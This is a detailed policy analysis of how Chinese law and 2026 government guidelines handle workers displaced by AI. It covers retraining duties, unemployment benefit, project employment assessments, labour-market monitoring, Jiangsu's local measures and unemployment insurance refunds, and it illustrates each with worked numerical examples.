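National guidance could remove these differences, but the Supreme People's Court's first document setting out rules for disputes involving AI appears to leave the meaning of "objective circumstances" to local courts. The court issued these opinions, which have 24 articles, on 7 September 2026. Its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), describes rules on areas including personality rights, personal data, self-driving cars and intellectual property. It names the Civil Code and the Copyright Law among the laws the opinions are based on, but not the Labor Contract Law. The China Youth Daily report on the press conference, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), covers faked voices, price discrimination by algorithm and copyright, and mentions no rule on dismissal.

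The Supreme People's Court has other ways to deal with the question. Its opinions leave out issues on which it found no consensus, such as whether AI output can have copyright. According to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article from the courts' newspaper, the court plans to guide lower courts on such issues through reference cases and answers to judges' questions until it is ready to write a rule. Article 22 of the opinions also tells courts to make full use of the national case database to apply the law consistently. If the court added a dispute like Zhou's or Wei's to that database, judges elsewhere would have more reason to follow it than to follow a typical case from another city.

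## Retraining and job transfers, and who pays for them

Courts have counted a lack of training against employers that dismissed workers because of AI, but a worker who wants retraining before losing the job is in a weaker position. Chinese law has long required companies to train their staff and set aside money for it, though each company largely decides who is trained and in what. Most help with moving to another employer comes from the state, and much of it starts only after the worker has left.

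### Training duties that already bind employers

Under Article 68 of the Labor Law, an employer must set up a vocational training system, set aside and spend training funds under state rules, and train its workers in a planned way that suits its circumstances. Workers in technical trades must receive training before they start. The Vocational Education Law, rewritten in 2022, repeats the general duty and requires an employer that sends staff to a vocational school or training provider to pay their wages while they study.

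Older documents set the amount that companies should put aside for staff education. In 2002 the State Council told ordinary companies to set aside 1.5 percent of total wages, and 2.5 percent if they were profitable and had demanding technical work and heavy training needs. In 2006 the finance ministry and other agencies listed what the money could pay for, including training for people who change posts, and reserved at least 60 percent for front-line staff. Chinese tax rules let companies deduct staff education spending of up to 8 percent of wages from their taxable income, a limit the tax authorities raised from 2.5 percent in 2018, but companies do not have to spend that much.

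If the 2,000 employees of the online retailer in the earlier example earn 8,000 yuan a month on average, the payroll is 192 million yuan a year, and 1.5 percent of it is 2.88 million, or 1,440 yuan per employee. If the retailer spent all 2.88 million on the 200 customer service workers it wanted to replace, each would have 14,400 yuan for courses, which is less than two months' wages.

A worker has no personal claim to this fund. If a company fails to train its staff or set the money aside, the authorities can order it to do so. If it refuses, the local government can collect the amount the company should have set aside and spend it on vocational education in general. Labor arbitrators can hear disputes about training, but Article 68 sets no hours or subjects, so they would have little basis for ordering a company to send a translator on a particular course. She would have a better case if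 her contract or a collective contract promised the training.

Retraining can also commit a worker to staying with the company. Under Article 22 of the Labor Contract Law, an employer that pays for special technical training may agree with the worker on a minimum period of service. If she leaves early, she may have to repay the part of the cost for the time she has not served. Ordinary job training does not justify such a clause, but an expensive course in robot maintenance might. If AI then takes over her new job and the company dismisses her for that reason, she has not broken the agreement and owes nothing.

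### The May 2026 action plan

Reports on the May action plan linked retraining to AI more directly than task 6 of the October guidelines does, but they differed on how firm the request to companies was. In *China calls for worker retraining as AI reshapes economy*, a summary for the regulatory news service MLex, Yonnex Li (2026) wrote that China would "push" companies to provide retraining when they deploy AI, and in the next paragraph that it would "require" them to. In *China unveils action plan to stabilize employment, expand hiring*, published in China Daily, Li Lei (2026) described the plan as "encouraging" companies to retrain affected workers.

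"Encouraging" fits this type of document better. The State Council Leading Group on Employment Promotion and Labor Protection's *Action Plan for Stabilizing, Expanding and Improving the Quality of Jobs* (2026) opens with a notice directing the group's member bodies and four other government agencies, but not companies, to carry out the plan within their own responsibilities. The plan is also a normative document, so it could not lawfully impose a new training duty on private employers, whatever verb it used. Officials can still press companies to offer courses, but companies can legally decline.

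The plan is firmer with state-owned enterprises, which must raise the proportion of campus recruitment by more than 5 percentage points, according to Li Lei's *Action plan unveiled to stabilize employment* (2026). Li reports no comparable figure for retraining. The government plans its own courses in AI and service work. Li also mentions retraining programs that would help workers in traditional industries adapt to AI before they lose their jobs, but does not explain who would run or pay for them.

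### Public courses and job services

Under task 9 of the October guidelines, local governments are to encourage young people, migrant workers and the unemployed to enroll in their AI courses. The text mentions "order-based" (订单式) training, in which a provider prepares people for jobs that employers have specified. It also suggests using public and company training centers. Free online courses are meant to reach everyone else.

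The services in task 12 are closer to what a displaced worker needs, because they go beyond training. But only eligible workers can get them, and the General Office does not set out the conditions. A worker therefore has to find out what her city already offers and whether she qualifies.

In Shanghai, a displaced worker's access to training can depend on whether she is still employed. In March 2026 the city's human resources bureau set out a 40-hour course for an "AI promoter" (人工智能推介官) certificate in *关于开展2026年度人工智能推介官培训认证工作的通知* (2026). Districts may offer it to registered unemployed people, flexible workers and students, among others. Someone still on a company's payroll does not fit that list, so during a buffer period she would normally need her employer to arrange the course, or she would need a place in a separate program with its own rules. Once out of work, she would become eligible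 for the district course if she met the local registration rules.

The June five-year plan for employment aims for 10 million subsidized training places a year, according to Zhang Ying. Shanghai alone planned 650,000 for 2026 in its action plan for a "year of skills improvement", which combines training with employers' requirements, skills tests and job services. These figures count places, so a person who takes two courses counts twice. The training also covers far more than AI, including elderly care and domestic work.

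### Unemployment benefit and the skills allowance

A displaced worker can draw unemployment benefit if she meets three conditions, which 新京报 summarizes from the Social Insurance Law:

- she and her employer paid unemployment insurance contributions for at least a year;
- she did not give up the job voluntarily;
- she has registered as unemployed and wants to find work.

The insurance fund also pays her basic medical insurance contributions while she receives the benefit.

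The benefit lasts up to 12 months for workers with one to five years of contributions, up to 18 months for those with five to ten years, and up to 24 months for those with ten years or more. Provinces set the amount below the local minimum wage but above the minimum living allowance for city residents. The translator in the earlier example, with six years' service and 20,000 yuan a month, could receive the benefit for up to 18 months if she had contributed throughout, but it would replace only a small part of her wage. She could lose it if she refused suitable work or training offered by the authorities without good reason.

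Guo, the subtitle translator who negotiated an extra month at her company, could apply on the same terms. Her company cut her post, so she should count as having lost the job involuntarily, unless she signed a resignation letter to get the extra month. That month would only have delayed the benefit, because she was still employed.

Workers can also claim a skills allowance from the unemployment insurance fund. Xinhua reported in July that the human resources ministry and three other departments had renewed the allowance in mid-2026 and opened it to people drawing unemployment benefit. Claimants need a year of contributions and a vocational certificate in an occupation on the local shortage list, a field that matches their company's industry, or a digital or green occupation. Most can claim once a year, though provinces may allow up to three claims for people with several certificates in shortage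 occupations.

Under Jiangxi's rules for 2026, workers receive an allowance of 1,000 yuan for a junior certificate, 1,500 for an intermediate one and 2,000 for a senior one. They cannot claim twice for the same level of the same occupation, or combine the allowance with a training subsidy for the same course. Because workers receive the money only after they qualify, it does not help those who cannot afford the fee in advance or who have to stop working to study.

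| Support | Who pays | Who can get it | Can a worker insist on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General staff training | Employer, from a fund of at least 1.5 percent of payroll | Staff the employer selects | Rarely, unless a contract promises it |
| Buffer period and transfer support under task 6 | Employer | Workers affected by a large AI rollout | No |
| Guidance, courses and referrals under task 12 | Public funds | Displaced workers who meet existing local rules | Only as far as those rules allow |
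| Skills allowance | Unemployment insurance fund | Insured workers and benefit recipients with a listed certificate | Yes, if they qualify |
| Unemployment benefit | Unemployment insurance fund | Insured people who lost work involuntarily | Yes, if they qualify |

The insurance fund covered 251 million people at the end of September 2026, according to officials at the 10 October press conference. That is about a third of the country's workforce, which also includes farmers and many self-employed people.

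### JD.com's plan for 700,000 workers

The largest company program so far is JD.com's "Nirvana Plan" (涅槃计划), which, according to Zhang Ying, JD announced at a business forum in June 2026. Because it expects robots to eventually replace couriers, the company wants to send 700,000 front-line workers in batches to more than 120 partner vocational schools, where they would learn to maintain and repair robots and diagnose faults. Robots already do 90 percent of the former manual work at JD's Beijing sorting center, according to reports cited by Yuan Zhenshan (2026) in *AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”*, a comment in Science and Technology Daily.

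Zhang puts the number of robot maintenance jobs at about 10,000, or one for every 70 trainees. She gives no source or date for this estimate, and it may be too low if JD's robot fleet grows quickly. Other companies will need technicians too. JD could also phase in the robots over many years, so that some couriers retire or leave before robots take over their routes. But even ten times as many maintenance jobs would be enough for only one trainee in seven.

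JD's customer service department offers a better example of a successful transfer. Yuchen, the agent who became an AI trainer, can use his old experience to recognize bad answers. JD reports several thousand such moves, but that figure does not cover how many others left or what the new roles pay.

### Whether retraining leads to a job

Training targets in China often measure participation. Shanghai wants to issue 50,000 AI promoter certificates in 2026, and up to 30 percent of each district's certificates may go to people who did well in a skills contest. Under the city's notice, districts are to survey trainees and their employers after the course about how satisfied they are. The notice sets no target for how many trainees find a job or keep the one they have.

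Shenzhen links training to vacancies more closely. 新京报 reports that companies seeking official backing to lead a local training network must be able to bring in at least five other firms, and that the network must be able to offer at least 300 jobs. The companies and schools then design courses around real production work. The job requirement makes it more likely that the jobs exist, but it does not guarantee any trainee a post.

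China has retrained displaced workers before, during the mass layoffs at state-owned enterprises in the 1990s. *Evaluating Job Training in Two Chinese Cities* (Bidani, Blunch, Goh and O'Leary, 2009) compared laid-off workers who had taken public courses with similar workers who had not. Retraining helped people find jobs in Wuhan but had little effect in Shenyang. The economy and the courses have changed greatly since then, so the results cannot predict how an AI course will perform. But they show why officials need a comparison group to judge retraining, since some trainees would have found work anyway.

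Evidence from the AI period is more limited. *智能时代的就业生态韧性建构*, a Chinese study based on 405 questionnaires and 40 interviews, found that reskilling lagged behind the changes AI was making to employment. The study did not track whether trainees moved into new jobs.

Huanqiu cites market data showing 3.5 openings for every available AI technician and 5.2 for every robotics technician. Supporters of retraining can point to these shortages, but the ratios concern people who already have the skills, and a 40-hour course will not turn a courier or subtitle translator into an engineer. Experience with AI does not guarantee a comparable job either. Zhou, the AI quality supervisor who won his case in Hangzhou, had still not found one more than a year later, according to Zhang Ying.

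*减缓AI替代冲击 释放就业发展新动能* (Shen Wei, 2026), a commentary for China Youth Daily, recommends helping people into jobs close to their old ones instead of steering everyone toward writing algorithms. Shen, who teaches at Central China Normal University, also notes that new jobs may appear in another region or industry, or long after the old ones have gone. Yuchen's move avoided all of these problems, but a shoe factory worker in her fifties who has only ever stitched uppers may face several at once. Yuan says older workers with a single skill will find the change hardest.

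A course is therefore most likely to help when a specific vacancy exists and the worker already has part of the skill the job requires. Companies that follow task 6 could make retraining more likely to work by identifying the vacancy first. Shen would also have them check how workers are doing after a transfer.

### Who should pay

The argument for making companies pay is that they benefit from replacing workers. If the retailer replaces 200 people on 8,000 yuan a month, it saves 19.2 million yuan a year in wages, before the cost of the AI system. Keeping all of them on full pay for six months would cost 9.6 million yuan. These figures give a sense of scale to Zhang Ying's argument that the company should bear part of the cost it passes on to others. The Renmin University professor who wrote in China Education Daily says companies also have a duty to reorganize work before cutting staff,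 so that people keep part of each process and learn to use AI in their normal work.

An employer that has to pay for displacement will weigh that cost before it automates. If public funds cover the whole cost, a project that saves the company a little and costs its workers a lot can still look profitable.

The case for public money rests partly on differences in what companies can afford. JD has strong cash flow and a reputation to protect, as Zhang notes, but most employers have less of both. A translation agency with eight employees may be adopting AI because its clients will no longer pay its old prices. If it had to fund months of wages and courses, it might close, and its workers would get nothing from it.

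Companies also have little reason to pay for skills that a worker will use elsewhere. The retailer gains from training an agent to supervise its AI system but not from training her as a nurse's aide, even if that is where the vacancies are. Public programs can pay for that training because it benefits the worker and the wider economy.

Most Chinese commentators, including Zhang, therefore want the cost of the transition to be shared. Shen argues that workers should not have to bear it alone. Neither proposes a figure for each side's share. In a workable division, the employer would pay for the period before dismissal and for training toward its own vacancies, and public funds would cover courses for other industries and income after the contract ends. The October guidelines roughly follow this pattern, except that the employer's part is voluntary.

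Companies already contribute to the public part, because employers and workers jointly finance the unemployment insurance fund. But these contributions and the compulsory training fund both depend on payroll. If the retailer cuts a tenth of its staff and those workers earned the average wage, its payroll and insurance contributions fall by about a tenth, and the minimum it must set aside for training drops by 288,000 yuan a year. A company therefore has to pay less toward helping displaced workers as it replaces more people with AI. Ma Yide's proposal for higher social insurance contributions from heavy users of AI would counter this, but the General Office left contribution rates out of the guidelines.

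## Assessing and monitoring job losses from AI projects

Officials can arrange courses and job referrals in time only if they know which jobs AI is about to eliminate. Under Task 7 of the guidelines, they are to assess the employment risk of certain AI projects during official review. Under Tasks 16 to 18, they are to watch for job losses across the economy and plan for large ones. Companies take part mainly as applicants or sources of data.

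### Which projects officials must assess

Task 7 concerns "AI application scenario projects" (人工智能应用场景项目). Chinese officials use "application scenario" for a practical setting in which someone puts a technology to work, such as driverless delivery on city streets. In Phoenix's reprint of the official text, the procedure for the riskiest projects has four steps:

1. Officials establish that the project belongs to a "market access field" (市场准入领域).
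2. They judge whether it may cause a relatively large shock to employment.
3. If so, they assess the employment risk while they review the project.
4. "Relevant departments" coordinate support for workers who have to change jobs.

For AI projects in all other fields, officials assess the risk "in light of actual conditions" (结合实际), which allows a local government to do very little. The instruction to coordinate support does not cover these projects, although workers who lose their jobs because of them may still qualify for the services in task 12.

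The second step is awkward because officials need a rough estimate of the job losses before they know whether they have to assess them. In practice, the company will probably provide the first estimate.

The General Office does not define "market access fields". The phrase most likely refers to the Market Access Negative List, which the state planning commission and the commerce ministry publish. The list names the businesses that investors may not enter and those they may enter only with official permission, such as banking, telecoms and ride-hailing. Businesses not on the list need no such permission. On this reading, task 7 covers AI projects in the businesses that need permission. The business site Huxiu read the sentence similarly when it republished Zhang Ying's analysis, since its summary refers to assessing employment risk during market access review.

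The phrase "market access fields" could also be read more narrowly. In 2024 the Communist Party and the State Council issued an opinion on market access that called for easier entry into new fields, including AI, partly by opening up application scenarios. The phrase could mean these new fields, and the review could be the one that selects pilot projects.

Under either reading, nothing prompts officials to assess a project they aren't already reviewing. The online retailer in the earlier example could therefore probably replace its 200 customer service workers without an assessment, because it doesn't need permission to buy the software. A bank needs a license to operate, but it usually doesn't need a new one to install a chatbot.

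A driverless taxi service is a better fit for an official assessment. Suppose a company applies to run 500 cars in a city where two drivers normally share each taxi. The cars could take over the work of about 1,000 drivers, while the company might hire 100 people to supervise and repair the cars. Most of the drivers would never have worked for the company, so they would not be among the staff it warns under task 6. An official assessment could still consider them.

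### No threshold, no method and no general permit

The guidelines neither list industries nor set a threshold for a large shock, as 新京报 notes. The assessment of the taxi project therefore depends heavily on how officials measure job losses. They could report the loss as 1,000 jobs or, in a city with 50,000 drivers, as 2 percent of drivers. They could also subtract the 100 new jobs or count them separately, and look at the first year or the first ten.

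Zhang Ying adds that the General Office did not prescribe a method. It also did not require officials to publish the results or consult the workers at risk.

The guidelines' most serious omission is that they set no consequence for a bad assessment result. Officials might reject the taxi project, approve it unchanged or ask the company to introduce the cars more slowly. The only follow-up in task 7 is support for workers, which suggests that the General Office expects most projects to go ahead.

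Task 7 therefore does not create a general permit for AI. 新京报 warns against taking it as a new approval for every AI project, and Zhang Ying writes that the assessment is not a separate license. The guidelines could not create one anyway, because they are only a normative document. If a taxi company met every legal condition for a permit and an authority refused it solely because drivers would lose work, the authority would risk losing in court.

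Officials have more freedom when they hand out subsidies or places in a pilot program. The first instruction in Task 7 is to steer innovation resources toward uses of AI with high potential to create jobs. A project that scores badly may therefore be more likely to lose public money than permission to operate.

Zhang Ying still considers this the most significant passage in the guidelines, because an assessment built into an existing review could become a real checkpoint. She expects ministry guidance and local rules to make the assessment a practical compliance step within one to two years. That is plausible for projects that already need approval or funding, but extending the assessment to ordinary software purchases would require a law or regulation.

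### Earlier employment assessments

Task 7 applies an existing idea to AI. In September 2024 the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued an opinion on employment-first policy. It called on officials to assess job creation and unemployment risk when they draw up major policies, decide on major projects or plan where to locate major industries, 新京报 reports. The national five-year plan adopted in 2026 also calls for these assessments in all three cases, according to *促进高质量充分就业* (2026), a commentary by the news site The Paper.

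The June 2026 employment plan went further than Task 7, which mentions an assessment only at the time of review. The plan made the number of jobs a project provides an important consideration in investment decisions. It also told officials to keep tracking staffing, jobs gained and lost, and unemployment risk after a project starts, and to adjust policies and projects already under way. If the taxi company began with 20 cars and added the other 480 over five years, an assessment of the first 20 would miss most of the effect, and officials would have to rely on the June plan's broader instruction to track the rest.

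In July the human resources ministry and three other agencies said they wanted to speed up work on a system specifically for assessing AI's effect on employment, as Jiemian reported in *人社部：加快建立人工智能就业影响评估体系* (2026). The State Council backed this work in the October guidelines, but they did not include a method for making the assessments.

Hunan Province has the most experience. Its human resources authorities began evaluating major policies and projects in September 2024, using five indicators for the wider economy and five for individual cases. The indicators include job opportunities, working conditions, pay and social protection. *湖南：政策项目先过“就业关”* (2026) in Guangming Daily reports that provincial, city and county officials had received 1,291 applications by July 2026. They had helped 788 documents and projects with clear employment benefits go ahead, written plans for unemployment risks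 in 17 cases and asked for changes before approval in one. The article mentions no outright rejections.

These figures do not show whether Hunan's projects were mostly harmless or its officials mostly lenient. One evaluation covered the province's 2025 work plan for the "low-altitude economy", meaning drones and light aircraft. Officials predicted 25,000 new jobs a year and later organized training for 4,536 drone operators. Task 7 calls for this kind of follow-up, but the training prepared people for new jobs and did not help anyone whose job was disappearing.

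Hunan also set itself a target of at least 500 evaluations in 2026, which a People's Daily commentary, *将“就业友好”融入发展过程* (2026), cites with approval. Such a target rewards officials for completing evaluations, whether or not the evaluations change anything. To give the results more weight, Xintian, a county in the province, links them to funding and performance reviews, according to Chen Wenhua's commentary *让政策先过“就业关”* (2026). But much of Xintian's work involves removing contradictory or burdensome conditions from the government's own policies, so the pressure falls on government departments, not on companies that cut jobs.

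### Tiantai county

Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang Province, had assessed 13 major projects by the end of November 2025. 新京报 reports that the organization building the project first submits a self-assessment, and the county's human resources officials then assess the number of posts and their stability, pay and worker protections. Where necessary, the officials invite experts and other departments to give a third-party opinion.

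Tiantai county suspended one of the projects, a platform for running a virtual power plant, which uses software to coordinate many small sources of electricity as if they were one plant. The assessment found that registering a company locally would be difficult and that the project would create too few local jobs. Nothing in the account suggests that the project would have put anyone out of work.

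Another project, to improve the county's capacity for connected devices, did involve AI. Here too, officials were looking for people to fill new posts. They found that the project needed specialists in areas such as AI data modeling, whom the county would have to bring in from elsewhere, and they began working with other departments on training.

These were general assessments of major projects, not AI assessments, so county officials would look mainly at what an investment would bring to their own residents. If a company in Tiantai employed 30 engineers to develop a customer service system, the county would record 30 good jobs, even if the system replaced 200 agents in another province. An AI assessment would have to include jobs lost at the companies using the system, which county officials are not well placed to count.

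新京报 notes that a project can add technical posts while removing operators' posts, and that the new jobs may not suit the people who lose the old ones. It also notes that gains and losses can come at different times. A single net figure would hide both problems, so a useful assessment would list jobs lost and jobs created separately, with dates and places.

Zhejiang officials accept that their assessments need work. In November 2026, the provincial government reported to the legislature that demand for some entry-level and standardized jobs had fallen. According to *让普通劳动者多一份笃定* (2026), a Zhejiang Daily report on the session, a supervision group from the legislature recommended focusing the assessments more on AI and clarifying the limits of replacing people with technology. The province is drafting its own document to implement the guidelines.

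### Early warning and plans for mass unemployment

Most AI adoption will never go through a project review, so officials will have to find its effects in labor market data. Under task 16, government departments are to share data on AI-related industries and on employment, and to build models that analyze it by region and industry in order to detect risks earlier. The General Office does not specify which data they should share or what change in the figures should trigger a warning.

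Task 17 adds a special survey of how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates and replaces, and how the demand for skills is changing. It also provides for research centers on AI and employment at existing universities and institutes. The survey could fill the largest gap in the official statistics, which record whether people have work but not whether they lost their last job because of AI.

Task 18 brings job losses from AI into the government's existing arrangements for preventing and handling large-scale unemployment. Officials are to draw up contingency plans and respond jointly to labor disputes connected with AI. The State Council's June plan had already made avoiding large-scale unemployment a minimum requirement of employment policy and allowed local governments that can afford it to set up reserve funds for employment risks. These arrangements are designed for large-scale job losses,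 so a translation agency that dismissed all eight of its employees would probably not trigger them.

### What officials could learn about a company

Officials already hold much of the relevant information. Employers pay social insurance contributions for named employees, so the records show when a company's insured workforce shrinks. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that the authorities also intend to use industrial electricity consumption and mobile payment data. The June plan refers only to a better monitoring network and more data sharing. Jiangsu's measures mention electricity and wage payments.

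Officials would learn more from combining sources than from any one of them. If a factory's electricity use stays level while its insured workforce falls from 600 to 450, it has probably kept up production with fewer of its own employees. Automation is one explanation, but the factory may instead have replaced them with agency workers, whom the agency insures.

For the online retailer, the data could show the following:

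| Source | What officials could see | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Social insurance records | 200 fewer insured employees, and when they left | Why they left; any agency workers |
| Unemployment benefit claims | Former agents who claim, and roughly when they lost their jobs | People who found work quickly or signed resignation letters |
| Report on an economic layoff | The planned cuts, before they happen | Departures by agreement |
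| Electricity use | Very little, if the AI runs in another company's data center | Nearly all of the change |
| Special survey under task 17 | The AI system, the jobs it replaced and the skills now needed | Anything the retailer leaves out or describes differently |

Only the layoff report and possibly the survey would reach officials before the workers left. The other sources record job losses after they happen, but they could still help officials prepare for similar cuts at other retailers. If 200 people disappeared from the insurance records within a month and the retailer had reported no layoff, labor officials would also have reason to ask how those workers' contracts ended and whether that complied with existing law.

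How far officials could use the survey in this way depends on its legal form, which the General Office left open. Under China's Statistics Law, companies must answer official statistical surveys truthfully, but officials may use answers that identify a company only for statistics. An official survey would probably produce better data on AI and jobs, but labor inspectors could not use the retailer's answers against it. A voluntary questionnaire from a research center would not carry that duty to answer, and companies that had replaced many people would have little reason to fill it in.

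## How employers are expected to be held to the guidelines

The October guidelines set no penalty for companies that ignore them and no deadline for companies to act. They also don't require companies to report anything or give workers the right to sue a company that ignores them. According to the closing part of the official text, as reprinted by Phoenix, human resources authorities and development and reform departments at every level of government are to coordinate the work, make sure the measures are carried out and publicize them. Officials must report major matters to the party leadership and the State Council.

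Officials who want a company to follow task 6 must therefore rely on powers and money that exist for other purposes. A worker has only limited recourse against officials. She can seek administrative review or sue if a local office refuses her a course that local rules entitle her to, but she has no case against an office for not asking her employer to set up a buffer period.

### Jiangsu's measures and other local rules

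Jiangsu, a manufacturing province north of Shanghai, went further than the General Office in its employment measures of September 2026, a month earlier. 新京报 reports that the measures propose exploring an unemployment buffer period and a "reasonably set" minimum rate of human participation (人工参与率最低标准) in labor-intensive industries. The newspaper stresses that the minimum is only an idea to explore, and the province has not announced a figure.

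A minimum rate of human participation would limit how far a company can automate, whereas a buffer period concerns how it treats the workers it replaces. To set a minimum, officials would have to decide what to measure. Suppose a clothing factory with 100 sewing workers buys machines that do half the stitching and keeps all 100 workers to run them. The human share is 50 percent if officials count stitches and 100 percent if they count jobs. A factory that automates because nobody applies for its vacancies could also fall below the minimum without dismissing anyone.

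The province could not enforce such a minimum through a policy document, because a policy document is not allowed to add to companies' obligations without a legal basis. Its legislature would have to pass a regulation first. Factories might then move their automated lines to a neighboring province without one.

*江苏端出高质量就业“大礼包”* (Huang Hongfang, 2026) summarized the 19 measures in Xinhua Daily, the provincial party newspaper, without mentioning either idea, so an employer who relied on it would not know that the province was considering limits on automation. The article concentrates on 200,000 new jobs a year for graduates and 3 million subsidized training places over five years, a third of them in AI.

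Jiangsu's five-year employment plan, dated 22 November, is firmer in tone, but its instructions are for officials. In *江苏省“十五五”促进高质量充分就业规划*, the General Office of the Jiangsu Provincial Government (2026) tells them to include employment impact assessments in "social stability risk assessments" (社会稳定风险评估), which Chinese authorities use to predict whether a major decision will cause protests or other unrest. Local leaders have strong reasons to avoid unrest, so job losses may count for more in these reviews than in a separate employment report. Like the project assessments in task 7, however, the reviews are unlikely to cover a company that simply buys software.

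Two other instructions in the plan could bring officials into contact with such a company. Officials are to set up a system for keeping in touch with key companies about staffing, and to improve the response to large-scale layoffs by tracking changes in companies' workforces. The plan also calls for regular and emergency reports, but does not specify whether companies or local offices must file them. If the online retailer in the earlier example were one of the key companies, an official might ask about its 200 customer service workers before any of them left. The retailer could answer vaguely, but it would know that officials were monitoring its staffing.

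The November plan's passages on assessment, monitoring and layoffs do not mention a buffer period or a minimum rate of human participation. The province had raised both ideas in September, and these passages are where instructions on them would fit best.

Jiangsu has done more for platform workers, such as couriers and drivers. In *江苏多维度筑牢新就业形态劳动者权益保障体系* (2026), Huang describes official compliance standards and a checklist of employment risks for companies. In August the province's human resources department signed an agreement with JD.com that includes regular guidance on lawful employment. In October the freight platform Zhongchu Zhiyun signed a collective contract covering how its software assigns orders and how it pays and penalizes drivers. The department's head, Zhu Congming, wants provincial legislation on these workers' rights.

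The province could follow the same path, from checklist to regulation, for staff displaced by AI. So far it has announced legislative work only for platform workers. Their case is also easier because platforms still need their labor, while a company that agrees to a six-month buffer period for displaced staff pays for work it no longer needs.

Local help for displaced workers tends to come from the government. In July the city of Suqian, also in Jiangsu, published eight measures for people who had lost their jobs to technology, none of which involves their former employers. *宿迁市推出八项措施促进新型就业困难人员就业* (崔 and 高, 2026) reports that the city keeps a register of these people and offers each one career consultation, one explanation of the available policies, five job leads and one course or work placement. The city also provides cheap premises or free market stalls, and temporary public jobs such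 as looking after rivers or helping to direct traffic.

Before the guidelines came out, the human resources bureau in Changzhou, another Jiangsu city, said it would explore employment impact assessments. It was replying to a member of the city's political advisory body who had asked for a way to redirect vulnerable workers affected by AI into other jobs (The Paper, *政协委员关注人工智能对就业影响*, 2026). Zhejiang was still drafting its document on the guidelines in November.

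Local rules could become the strongest available way to hold employers to the guidelines, because a provincial legislature can create duties and fines. For now they add little pressure on private employers, because the local provisions closest to task 6 are themselves only proposals to explore.

### Refunds of unemployment insurance contributions

The clearest financial reward for keeping staff is a partial refund of unemployment insurance contributions. The policy dates from 2015, and the government renewed it in mid-2026 in the same notice as the skills allowance. Xinhua reports that large companies can get back up to 30 percent of the previous year's contributions, and small and medium-sized ones up to 60 percent, if they laid off few or no people that year. They may spend the money on retraining staff for other posts, but also on social insurance or running costs.

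Provinces set the detailed conditions for the refund. In Jiangxi, a company must have paid its contributions in full for at least 12 months and kept its layoff rate to 5.5 percent or less, according to 方维芳 (2026), in *江西延续实施稳岗返还、一次性扩岗补助等政策*. The layoff limit is 20 percent for companies with up to 30 insured employees. Officials find eligible companies by matching data and offer them the refund, so companies do not have to apply.

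A 2021 notice from the Jiangxi human resources department and five other agencies, *关于延续实施部分减负稳岗扩就业政策措施的通知*, defined the "layoff rate" more narrowly than the term suggests, as the number of people who newly drew unemployment benefit during the year divided by the average number of insured employees. The refund was based on the combined contributions of the company and its employees. A 2024 draft notice from Guangdong, *关于延续实施失业保险援企稳岗政策的通知*, uses a similar definition and puts contributions at 0.8 percent of wages for employers and 0.2 percent for employees until the end of 2025.

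Suppose the online retailer is in Jiangxi, the 2021 formula still applies and the combined contribution rate is still 1 percent. The retailer has 2,000 employees who earn an average of 8,000 yuan a month, and 200 of them leave in the middle of the year. Its average workforce for the year is 1,900, its payroll is 182.4 million yuan and its contributions are 1.824 million. As a large company it could get back 30 percent of that, or 547,200 yuan. Whether it does depends on what happens to the 200:

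| What happens to the 200 agents | People counted | Layoff rate | Refund (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 leave and claim benefit | 200 | 10.5% | 0 |
| 60 move to other posts in the company, 140 leave and claim | 140 | 7.3% | 0 |
| 100 go straight to other employers, 100 claim | 100 | 5.3% | 547,200 |
| 100 sign resignation letters, 100 claim | 100 | 5.3% | 547,200 |

(In the second row the average workforce is 1,930, because 60 of the agents stay.)

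The refund rewards the result in the third row, which task 6 is meant to encourage. But the retailer gets the same refund in the fourth row, where it has persuaded 100 people to sign away their benefits, because neither group draws benefit. The 重庆市人力资源和社会保障局 (2022) made this gap explicit in Chongqing when it excluded voluntary resignations from the staff reductions it counted for refunds, along with retirements, deaths and moves within a corporate group.

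The retailer could also spread the cuts over two years. If 100 agents left each year, its rate would stay just below 5.5 percent even if all of them claimed.

The refund is too small to change the decision. The amount the retailer would lose equals about ten days of the wages it saves by replacing the 200 agents, and would cover less than 6 percent of the cost of keeping them on full pay for six months. For a translation agency with eight employees on the same average wage, the refund would be about 4,600 yuan a year. The agency could let one person go and still receive it, but would lose it if it let two go.

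Another payment in the same national notice may reward companies for replacing workers. A company that hires a jobless recent graduate, or a registered unemployed person aged 16 to 24, can receive up to 1,500 yuan per hire once it has paid their insurance for three months. The official who explained the rules to Xinhua mentioned no layoff limit for this subsidy. If the retailer dismissed the 200 agents and then hired 50 such graduates to supervise its AI system, it could collect up to 75,000 yuan.

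Neither payment requires a company to have warned or trained its staff. The ministry could add that condition, but officials would then have to check letters and training records, and could no longer pay refunds automatically from insurance data.

### Labor inspection and informal pressure

Labor inspectors enforce existing law, and the guidelines give them no new powers. Under the State Council's 2004 regulation on labor inspection, they can enter workplaces, question people, copy documents and order corrections. They check written contracts, wages, working hours, social insurance and the special protections for women, among other things. They do not normally decide whether a dismissal was lawful. If a worker complains that AI was not a valid reason to dismiss her, they will direct her to arbitration.

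Inspectors can act when an employer plainly owes a worker money. If the translator in the earlier example received no severance after a lawful dismissal, inspectors could order the company to pay the 120,000 yuan. Under Article 85 of the Labor Contract Law, a company that misses the deadline in such an order must pay the worker an extra 50 to 100 percent of the amount owed, here 60,000 to 120,000 yuan.

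They could also intervene if a company stopped paying wages or insurance contributions during a buffer period while the contract was still running. They cannot make the company start or extend a buffer period.

Under Task 13, officials are to act, using existing law, against employers whose algorithms discriminate in employment or violate workers' privacy and right to rest. If the retailer used a scoring system to choose which agents to keep, and the system gave women lower scores for taking maternity leave, officials would have a legal basis to act against the discrimination. The retailer could still replace the whole team, though.

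Officials can also put pressure on companies informally. In June 2026 Bloomberg News wrote that the government had "reportedly" begun warning employers, particularly technology companies, not to cut jobs as they adopted AI. The Next Web's *China’s state-run Workers’ Daily calls for a ‘dam’ to protect labour rights* describes warnings against cutting jobs "openly" and adds that companies that raise productivity with AI and keep their headcount can expect better treatment from regulators and state media. Neither report names an official, a company or a document, so the warnings are plausible but poorly documented.

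A warning against cutting jobs protects workers if companies follow it, but a warning against cutting them openly mainly protects the government from bad news. The second kind of warning would also work against task 6, because a company that tells 200 people in advance that AI will take over their work has announced an AI layoff. A company that expects trouble for this has a reason to keep quiet and call the cuts a reorganization.

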